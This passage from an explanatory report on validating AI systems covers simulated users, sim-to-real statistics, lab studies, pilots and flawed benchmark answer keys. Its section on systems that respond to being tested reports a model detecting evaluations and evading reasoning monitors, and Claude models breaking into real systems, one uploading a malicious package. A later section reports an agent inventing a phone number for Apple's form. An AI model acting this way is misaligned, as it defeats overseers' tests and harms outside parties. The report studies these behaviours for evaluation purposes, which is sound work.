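so a simulated customer who is polite twice as often as people scores 67. The other two scores cover the agent's success rate, with an error measure similar to E, and the customers' ratings of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues also compared separate groups of people with one another, which shows what a very good simulator could achieve:

| Score | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
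|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Error in the agent's success rate (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.096 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. In general, the simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

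The index does not show which purposes a simulated customer suits. GPT-4o wrote very unlike a human customer, but its error in the agent's success rate was only slightly larger than the error between two groups of people. An airline could reasonably use GPT-4o for a rough estimate of its agent's success rate, but it needs people to test how the agent handles angry or confused customers.

Both studies are limited as evidence about real service. The participants were acting out instructions and had no money of their own at stake. Each study also used the same agent with people and simulators, so neither shows whether simulated customers would rank two agents correctly. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human customers exposed different failures, so testing with simulated customers alone would miss some problems.

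### Short tabletop tasks and long household tasks

In tests, GPT-6 Astra picked up rigid objects and put them down about as reliably in reality as in simulation, succeeding in 17 of 18 real trials. It did much worse on other tasks. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts on three robots, folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot.

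These counts are small. At 95% confidence, 17 successes in 18 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, and 11 failures in a row are compatible with a rate as high as 24%. The comparison with simulation is also indirect because the conditions differed. In most of the simulated tests, the model could study recordings of successful attempts and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on one benchmark. On the real robots, it had written guidance from people but no recordings, and it usually had 60 minutes. A poor result on the real robots could therefore come from the simulator's errors, the missing recordings or the shorter time.

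According to the researchers' summary of the field, simulation predicts real results for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects. Nobody has yet shown this for long household activities, where predictions are likely to be less accurate, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a simulated robot completes each step of a task 99% of the time and the real one 97%, with independent steps. Their success rates over three steps are 97% and 91%, which is close enough for many purposes, but over 40 steps they are 67% and 30%.

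Long tasks are also harder to judge. In the simulated apartment, GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then left the door open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit. The door was closed by the end, so a check of the final state would have found nothing wrong. The judge in such a test relies on the state of the simulated world, so an error in how the simulator models a hinge can make a robot look clumsier or more skilful than it is. The apartment is still useful for finding failures, since anyone with a real robot and refrigerator can check whether this one also happens outside the simulation.

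### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

An assessor can use a biased simulator to estimate real-world performance if they run some of the trials both in simulation and in the real world. Luo and colleagues do this by adapting a standard statistical tool, the control variate, which is an easily collected measurement that correlates with one that is harder to collect.

Suppose the assessor of the valve cell wants to know the average closest distance between the arm and a worker's hand. The assessor stages n reaches at the real bench and repeats each in simulation. Let Fᵢ be the real distance and Gᵢ the simulated one. The assessor also simulates k further reaches, with distances G′ⱼ. The estimate of the real average is

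μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

The coefficient β sets how strongly the simulation adjusts the result. Its best value is the covariance of F and G divided by the variance of G, multiplied by k/(k + n).

For example, 50 paired reaches might have an average distance of 12 centimetres in reality and 15 in simulation, while thousands of further simulated reaches average 14. The 50 reaches were therefore slightly safer than usual, with an average simulated distance one centimetre larger. With β = 0.9, the estimate becomes 12 − 0.9 × (15 − 14) = 11.1 centimetres. The simulator overstates distances, but this error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

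The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the real and simulated results of the same trial. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (Var(F)/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)]

Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n. The n pairs are therefore worth n / [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] real trials, which approaches n/(1 − ρ²) as the number of simulated trials grows. For 50 pairs, this gives:

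| Correlation | Worth in real trials, 200 extra simulated trials | Worth in real trials, unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 139 |
| 0.95 | 180 | 513 |

If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.3, even unlimited simulation adds only as much information as five more real trials. An assessor can measure the correlation on a few pairs of simulated and real trials before running a large simulation.

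*SimFoundry* reports a different correlation. A simulator can rank several policies correctly and still fail to predict which individual trials of one policy will succeed.

In Luo and colleagues' driving data, 138 pairs of real and simulated results from intersections, plus 781 further simulations, gave an estimate as precise as 807 real samples would have. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and simulation barely improved the estimate. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. At that correlation, 145 pairs are as informative as 200 real trials, but the 50 training pairs bring the total to 195, so the method saves only five real trials.

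Badithela and colleagues use a related method that keeps β at 1 and gives a guaranteed confidence interval even for small samples. With 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.72, it reduced the number of real trials needed by about 25%. The formula above would predict a reduction of nearly half, so the guarantee requires more real trials. They warn that the usual intervals for control variates can be too narrow when there are few pairs, because the assessor has to estimate the variance from the same small sample. In their tests, adding more simulated trials made this problem worse.

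The correlation also depended on the choice of trials. Across the robot's four starting positions, one of them much harder than the rest, it was 0.59. Without the hard position it fell to −0.05, and the simulation saved no trials. The simulator predicted the large difference between hard and easy starts but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

The method does not work for rare failures. If none of the 50 paired reaches ends in a contact, F is 0 every time, its covariance with G is 0, and so is the estimated β. The simulated contacts, however many there are, then have no effect on the estimate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate averages, not rare extremes. An assessor can use the method for distances or delays, but still needs real trials or a strong argument to infer a contact rate from them.

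### Systems that respond to being tested

So far, the tested system has behaved the same whether or not the test was real, but advanced language models may not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

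If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is a mixture:

measured rate = q × r_test + (1 − q) × r_real

Here q is the share of runs that the model takes for tests, r_test is its failure rate in those runs, and r_real is its failure rate when it believes the work is real. If a model breaks a rule in 5% of the runs it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests, and it recognises four tests in five, its measured failure rate would be 1%. More runs would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. The assessor also can't read q directly from the model's written reasoning, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

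The system card doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, and a model could also behave worse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

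The four incidents show that the word "simulation" in an agent's instructions is a test condition. An assessor could measure its effect by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the failure rates. The incidents don't give a failure rate without the number of comparable runs, and they don't show how the same models act when nobody has told them that the world is simulated. Unusually polite customers and suspiciously tidy files may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested, so the realism of a test can affect the agent's behaviour. For any such experiment, the assessor has to check from outside the test environment that it has no connection to real systems, because the agent may not stop if it finds one.

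## What laboratory studies and pilots show

A laboratory study replaces the simulated worker or customer with a real person. The builders of the valve cell can observe how far people lean over the bench and when they start to trust the arm, instead of guessing. But participants who know they are being watched may behave differently than they would at work, just as a language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

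### What a laboratory study holds fixed

Researchers make participants comparable by giving them the same task, training, workload and session length, and by setting how often the system fails. Each choice limits the conclusions the results can support. A study of ten volunteers who sort valve parts for an hour after a short briefing shows how beginners behave in their first hour. A worker with two years' experience who is seven hours into a shift and behind schedule may behave quite differently.

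Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI as Collaborative Partner* that much work on human-AI teams takes place in fairly constrained settings, where people supervise agents that follow orders and both sides take turns speaking in complete, unambiguous sentences. In real teams, people switch roles as the situation changes.

A sensible practical choice in a study can change the workload. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a language model as an aid. To limit how much participants had to read, the researchers left out the 11.3% of eligible questions for which the model cited more than five passages. The model was no less accurate on these questions, so leaving them out did not raise its measured accuracy. But physicians at work would still encounter them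 and might not have time to check every passage.

### Why frequent faults overstate vigilance

The frequency of failures is especially hard to reproduce. Suppose the robot arm fails to slow down for a hand about once a year. A worker who reaches in 50 times an hour, eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would see about one failure in 88,000 reaches. Waiting for 20 failures would take about 20 years. Researchers might instead stage one at every tenth reach and see 20 in a four-hour session, but participants soon learn to expect them.

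Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell a signal from noise, shows how much this expectation can matter. Suppose the worker watches a cue, such as the arm's speed. Measured in standard deviations, it averages 0 when the arm is working normally and d when it is about to fail. The worker pulls back whenever the cue exceeds a threshold x. If faults have probability p, and a missed fault costs C times as much as pulling back needlessly, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

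x = d/2 + (1/d) ln[(1 − p)/(pC)]

With d = 4 and C = 100, this gives:

| | Fault at every tenth reach | One fault a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Share of faults missed | 0.5% | 38% |
| Needless withdrawals | 8% of reaches | about 10 a year |

In this model, the share of faults a person misses is about 80 times as large at work as in the laboratory, even with the same eyesight and priorities. If a missed fault is 10,000 times as bad as a needless withdrawal, the share missed falls to 7% at work and below 0.01% in the laboratory. These figures are illustrative, and people don't calculate such thresholds at work. The model also leaves out boredom and fatigue, which would probably widen the gap.

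A fairer test counts only each participant's first fault, after a long stretch without any, because people who have just encountered a fault watch for another. Each participant then provides only one trial, so trials aren't clustered by participant. To rule out a miss rate above 5% at 95% confidence, 59 people would all have to catch their first fault. Even so, people who have gone an afternoon without a fault may be more alert than people who have gone a year without one.

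Employers could instead insert harmless test faults into ordinary work. But workers who regularly encounter them will probably stay more alert, so the result holds only as long as the testing continues.

### Medical advice from language models

Despite these limits, a laboratory study can overturn a conclusion that tests of the AI alone seem to support. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each one, they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

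The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of three models or to a control group. Members of the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, until every group had 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

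| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

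The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, barely better than choosing from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

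Tests without real users did not predict these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

The participants were acting out symptoms, without pain or fear, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The measure "at least one relevant condition" is also easier to meet with a longer list, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so part of the gap between people and models may come from the scoring. The scoring doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose members answered the same questions.

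Bean and colleagues also replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time. Replacing them makes sense in a study of the quality of advice, but for somebody with a brain haemorrhage, getting no answer is also a failure. The results therefore provide little evidence about availability.

The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. A study of professionals, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a partly opposite result. Physicians became more accurate with a model's help but also relied on some of its wrong answers. Physicians know which symptoms matter and can better judge a suggestion, so this doesn't show that the public would benefit.

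*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which tested models without human participants, found that question format also affects how often a model appears to misjudge urgency.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A field study can expose problems that laboratory tasks leave out. Google Health trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

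Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected poor-quality photographs to protect its accuracy. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and when the connection was slow, one clinic screened only ten patients in two hours.

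An earlier accuracy test on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme included only gradable images, so it could not have revealed the rejections. If a system is right about 95% of the images it grades but rejects 21% of all images, only 75% of images lead to an immediate correct result. Whether a rejection counts as a failure depends on how evaluators define failure. A rejection causes no wrong diagnosis, but it makes the patient miss a day's work and may delay treatment.

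*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies expert committee, overstates the evidence when it says that the system "proved unusable" in the clinics. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and the MIT Technology Review article reports that the tool made her "unstoppable". The researchers also changed the procedure, according to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, and the clinics stopped automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected. This change in oversight policy could reduce needless journeys without any change to the neural network.

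*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was accurate in the clinics too. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same images, and raised about as many false alarms. But the programme referred 31.5% of all patients, whether for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected, so an average rejection rate is a poor forecast for the next clinic.

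### Shadow operation, limited pilots and staged release

Developers can reduce the harm from such surprises by exposing a system to real work in stages:

| Stage | What it exposes | Who bears the risk | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation: the system receives live inputs, but nobody acts on its outputs | Real inputs, missing data, delays and the AI's own errors | Nobody new, because the old procedure still decides | Errors and delays within limits set in advance, at every site |
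| Limited pilot: a few sites act on the outputs, with a safeguard | How people use the outputs, and the effects on other work | A small group, who should know about it and agree | Acceptable results for the whole system, with a separate estimate of results without the safeguard |
| Staged release: use grows step by step | Rare situations, new sites and changing habits | Ordinary users and bystanders, who may not know | An explanation for every failure, and a confidence bound low enough for the size of the next step |

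In the Thai clinics, shadow operation would have revealed the rejected photographs and slow uploads without sending anybody to another clinic, but not how nurses responded to a rejection. Similarly, the valve cell's builders could run a new hand detector while the old one still controls the arm. They would learn which hands the new detector misses, but not how workers react when it controls the arm.

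An assessor scoring a shadow system has to check both the cases in which the old and new systems disagree and a random sample of those in which they agree. Otherwise, an error that both systems make, such as missing grey gloves, goes unnoticed. The correct answers may also not be known until later. In a clinical study described in *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, researchers followed up after three months to find out which patients had cancer.

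The safeguard in a pilot is part of the tested system. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues protected patients by having a specialist reread every image. If a hospital later drops the specialist to save money, it can't rely on the combined results of the neural network and specialist. According to the separate figure for the network, it would miss 8.6% of sight-threatening cases on its own. In another limited pilot, Google Research and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are testing whether AMIE, a medical research system, can help take a patient's history before a visit.

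For a staged release, the developer can calculate how large the next step may be. Since n clean trials leave an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, the expected number of failures in a next stage of m trials could be as high as 3m/n. Keeping that number at or below h requires

m ≤ hn/3

After 3,000 trials without a failure, and with h = 1 (at most one expected failure per stage), the next stage may contain 1,000 trials. If those also pass without a failure, the following stage may contain 1,333. At this rate, growing the total tenfold takes eight stages. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a tenfold increase in one step, but only with strong prior confidence in the system. Without that confidence, such a step could bring up to 30 failures. If a failure would kill somebody, even one expected failure is far too many, so h has to be much smaller.

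Moving a system up a stage also requires a way to reverse the move. The National Academies committee expects users to discover surprises however thorough the tests are. It recommends assessing beforehand how easily people will notice unexpected behaviour and how easily staff can change the software to block its effects. A developer could rehearse a withdrawal during the pilot by removing the system without warning and timing how long the clinic or workshop takes to return to its old procedure. The committee also recommends user testing before each software update, so an update may send a system back to an earlier stage.

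### Testing for the unforeseen

Testers can create some unusual situations rather than wait for them to arise during a staged release. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAIL-ON, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, did this from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams designed agents and six evaluated them. A "firewall" kept the evaluators' plans from the designers, who might otherwise have prepared their agents for the surprises.

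The evaluators tested agents on games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and on image and activity recognition. They introduced eight kinds of change, including changes to objects, goals and the relations between pieces. In chess, for example, the rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return after a delay. Each trial began with ordinary instances of the task. The evaluators then introduced a change at a point unknown to the agent and kept it in place. They repeated the trials, introducing the change at different points, and ran the same series on a baseline agent that had no mechanism for handling novelty.

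Three measures score detection:

- the share of trials in which the agent reports novelty after it appears and not before;
- the average number of instances before it does so, counted only in those trials;
- the share of trials with a false alarm before the change.

The average detection delay means little without the share of changes detected. An agent that notices 20% of changes, all within three instances, has a shorter average delay than one that notices 90% within twelve.

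Two ratios score recovery. If P is performance on the task, α the tested agent and β the baseline agent, they are

reaction performance = P(α, after) / P(β, before)

task improvement = P(α, after) / [P(α, after) + P(β, after)]

Suppose the baseline control system for a valve cell handles 90% of reaches correctly, but this drops to 48% when a new supplier's shiny valves cause reflections on the bench. An adaptive system handles 72% correctly after the same change. Its reaction performance is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8, and its task improvement is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.48) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no advantage over the baseline. Evaluators also calculate both ratios for the first 10% of instances after the change, and task improvement for the last 10%, to distinguish quick recovery from slow recovery.

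Task improvement is relative, so a system that succeeds 2% of the time scores 0.67 against a baseline that succeeds 1% of the time, although both are useless. Recovery may also come too late for a machine that can injure people. If the arm hits a hand on the first reach after the change, good performance on the next 99 reaches does not undo the harm. The assessor of a valve cell should therefore also count failures before detection.

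Holder and colleagues report that how well agents reacted to novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it, and that describing the novelty did not significantly help them adapt. Some agents with no way to adapt still coped well because their methods did not depend on the details that changed. An assessor should therefore not treat accurate novelty detection as evidence that an agent will respond safely.

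These measures work with any AI paradigm because they need only the agent's reports and performance. They leave out the person, who in a valve cell may notice the reflections first. The National Academies committee points to a measure that would help, which is the time a person needs to take over again after being out of the loop. An assessor could introduce the novelty to the worker and the machine together and score the cell as a whole.

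The main limitation is that somebody had to think of each novel change in advance. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that true open-world tasks are those "we have not yet considered". Even if a system handles every hidden change, the resulting bound on its failure rate applies only to changes drawn from the same source, not to those nobody on the evaluation team would think of. Drawing on incident reports or asking workers from other shops would widen the source but not remove the limitation. Keeping the tests hidden also makes them hard for outside reviewers to verify.

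### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can let a system work where surprises occur naturally instead of inventing them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI agents. In an open-world evaluation, an agent carries out one or a few long, messy tasks, usually with real services and users. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

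For their own evaluation, the researchers asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four were because of Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a software crash, and one was because the agent had lost track of its login details.

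The agent succeeded, but the logs show that it made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval would have been a poor test of whether the app worked.

Kapoor and colleagues see such evaluations mainly as early warnings of what agents may soon do widely. An automated benchmark might have scored the run as a failure at the first security dialogue that only a person could answer. They also list serious limitations:

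- other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and the internet changes between runs;
- differences between runs of one agent can exceed the differences between agents;
- judging the result takes experts and a lot of time;
- logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may overlook important behaviour;
- human help makes it hard to say how much the agent achieved alone.

They recommend documenting each intervention, publishing the logs, rehearsing the set-up and having a second system watch for problems during the run. For a collaborative system, the record of interventions is a result, because it shows how much help the agent needs and whether people gave it in time. Whether the run succeeded still depends on how failure is defined. It did if failure means that no app appeared in the store, but not if failure includes giving false information to a third party.

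Kapoor and colleagues stress that a success under favourable conditions does not establish practical reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Showing a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. This run cost roughly $1,000, so 59 would cost about $59,000, and Apple's reviewers would have to examine 59 apps built only for the test.

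## How poor data undermines validation

A test's result depends on a record of what happened and a standard for judging it, whether the test takes place in a simulator, a laboratory or a working clinic. An error in either can change the measured failure rate even when the system stays the same, and running more trials won't correct the rate if they repeat the error.

### Recording what happened

Suppose the assessor of the valve cell counts near misses, defined as any moment when the moving arm comes within 20 centimetres of a person. The robot's log gives the arm's position and a separate camera gives the person's. If the camera's time stamps are 100 milliseconds late, the assessor compares each arm position with where the person was 100 milliseconds earlier. Somebody walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second then appears 16 centimetres too far away. An approach to within 10 centimetres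 is recorded as 26 centimetres, so the assessor doesn't count it as a near miss.

Setting both clocks at the start of a shift may not be enough. If they drift by 20 microseconds every second, they will be 100 milliseconds apart after about 83 minutes.

Lost signals do the most harm when they coincide with failures. A worker who leans over the bench may block the camera and is also more likely to touch the robot arm. Suppose the camera is blocked in 5% of reaches, and the worker touches the arm in 1 in 50 of those reaches but only 1 in 1,000 of the others. An assessor who discards the blocked recordings will report a contact rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate is almost twice as high.

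Software can fill gaps in a recording by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. Mehak, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *A roadmap for improving data quality through standards for collaborative intelligence*, recommend this for pupil-size recordings only when the gaps are small, and would mark gaps above 40 milliseconds as invalid. Filling a long gap in a hand's position could erase an important movement. In half a second, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second can reach 40 centimetres into the workspace and come back, while the line shows it at rest.

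A cautious assessor can count every missing trial as a failure. If three recordings are missing from a test of 2,995 reaches and the rest show no contact, counting the missing three as contacts raises the upper bound on the contact rate from 1.0 to 2.6 in 1,000.

Participants also spoil data by taking off a sensor or misunderstanding the task. Excluding them can make the system look better than it is, because some users of the deployed system will be confused too. If 10% of participants are confused and fail 20% of the time, while the rest fail 2% of the time, excluding the confused ones lowers the measured failure rate from 3.8% to 2%. The assessor should set exclusion rules in advance and report results both with and without the excluded participants.

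### Labels that come from people

To score a system, an assessor needs ground truth, the reference answers or measurements that count as correct. Force sensors can provide it for physical contact, but no instrument measures fatigue or stress directly, so researchers often ask people how they feel and treat their responses as ground truth.

Suppose a fatigue detector is right 95% of the time and the questionnaires used to check it are right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in only 81.5% of cases, so the detector looks much worse than it is. Related mistakes can make the detector look better than it is. If 30% of tired workers say they are fine, a detector trained on those answers may learn to reproduce them. It could then agree with every questionnaire and still miss 30% of tired workers. An assessor can check for this problem by comparing the answers with something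 observable, such as reaction times.

Flawed demonstrations can also undermine validation. According to *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, researchers who teach robots by demonstration commonly assume that the demonstrator is an expert and that the demonstration is the best possible one. But demonstrators get tired and have their own habits. If evaluators score a robot by how closely it copies the demonstrated path, a robot that copies a careless swing past a colleague scores higher than one that takes a safer path. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring the outcome, such as whether the robot put the part in place without touching anyone.

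### Errors in the answer key

Many tests of AI compare the system's output with an answer key. Let f be the true failure rate, a the share of correct runs that the key marks as failures, and b the share of failures that it marks as correct. The measured failure rate is

m = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a

If 3% of the key is wrong, and each error reverses the verdict, a and b are both 0.03. A true failure rate of 1% then gives m = 0.0097 + 0.0297, or about 3.9%. Three quarters of the recorded failures come from mistakes in the key. Even a perfect system would appear to fail about 90 times in 2,995 trials, so nobody could use this key to support a claim that a system fails once in 1,000 trials.

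An assessor who knew the key's error rate exactly could solve the equation for f, but in practice the assessor has to estimate that rate. If the estimate ranges from 2% to 3.5%, a measured rate of 3.9% is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2%.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the key passes half of all failures and rejects 0.5% of correct runs. The measured rate is then almost exactly 1%, but about half of the recorded failures are false and half of the real ones are missing.

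Both kinds occur in tests of customer-service agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every expected change to the database and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The run counted as a failure because the answer key required the agent's reply to contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

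Answer keys that accept failures are harder to notice. When a customer requests something that the airline's rules forbid, the database should stay unchanged, but it also stays unchanged if the agent crashes. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found 24, all from the airline set, on which the grader cannot distinguish a correct run from doing nothing. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks in the original τ-bench. Any evaluator can run such an agent before a test, and doing so takes little effort.

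Reviewing the recorded failures by hand would catch errors like the $1,628 total, but not failures that count as passes under the key. To find those, the assessor also has to review a random sample of the passes.

An answer key is easier to correct before anyone uses it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents deal with emotional customers, replayed the reference solutions by computer and reviewed all 580 test tasks by hand. Of these, 101 needed correction, or about one in six. A person also attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed, to confirm that a solution existed.

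### The flawed airline tasks in τ-bench

The airline tasks in the original τ-bench show how such errors affect different measures of reliability. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the 50 tasks and found errors in 24. In one, the airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants to do neither, but the answer key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate. Many instructions were also vague. In some tasks, the simulated customer has two credit cards on file and asks to pay with "the credit card", but the answer key accepts only one of them.

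Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors limited airline scores to about 70%. They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the original differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the clearer instructions may have made some tasks easier. Still, a buyer who relied on the original scores might have rejected the best of the three.

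Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 tasks with errors and kept the other 26. The project's *Benchmark* pages for the full set of 50 tasks and for the clean set each list 13 agents. Average accuracy is 44% on the full set and 62% on the clean set, while average calibration is 0.54 on the full set and 0.68 on the clean set. Average outcome consistency is 0.52 on both, and average robustness is 0.95 on the full set and 0.94 on the clean set.

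A wrong answer key lowers accuracy by counting correct runs as failures. It also lowers calibration, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident. If an agent always states 90% confidence, its calibration score is 0.54 when the key accepts 44% of its runs and 0.72 when the key accepts 62%.

Outcome consistency depends only on whether repeated runs get the same verdict. If a wrong answer key reverses every verdict on a task, four successes in five runs become one in five, but the score stays at 0.36. A task that no run can pass gets a perfect score of 1. Vague tasks lower the score, because an agent that picks between two credit cards at random passes about half the time and scores close to 0. Removing impossible and vague tasks can therefore raise or lower the average.

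Much of the error from poor data cancels out of a robustness score, because the score is a ratio of two accuracies. Suppose an agent solves 80% of sound tasks with the original instructions and 72% with rephrased ones. If half of all tasks are impossible, these figures fall to 40% and 36%, but the ratio is still 0.9. A stable consistency or robustness score is therefore not evidence that the answer key is sound.

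Auditors disagree about which tasks are flawed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the same 50 tasks before they learned of the earlier audit. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Then they had language models read the agents' logs and checked each task by hand. They found 25 flawed tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

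The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as automated auditors, found 92% and 96% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had flagged by hand. But about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks that the human auditors considered sound. AI can therefore narrow the search for flawed tasks, but people still have to make the final decision.

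Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average chance of succeeding on all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. These figures imply that the average on the flawed tasks was under 2%, so a flawed task usually guarantees failure on a measure that requires success every time.

### Test cases that differ from real use

Dropping flawed tasks can make a test less representative of real use. If tasks with complicated rules are more likely to have wrong answer keys, they will make up a smaller share of the cleaned test set than of the tasks real customers bring. Accurate records and correct answer keys do not compensate for this departure from the operational profile.

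Suppose a system succeeds in 99% of ordinary cases and 80% of hard ones. It would fail 1.95% of the time in a test where 5% of cases are hard, but 4.8% of the time in real use if 20% are hard.

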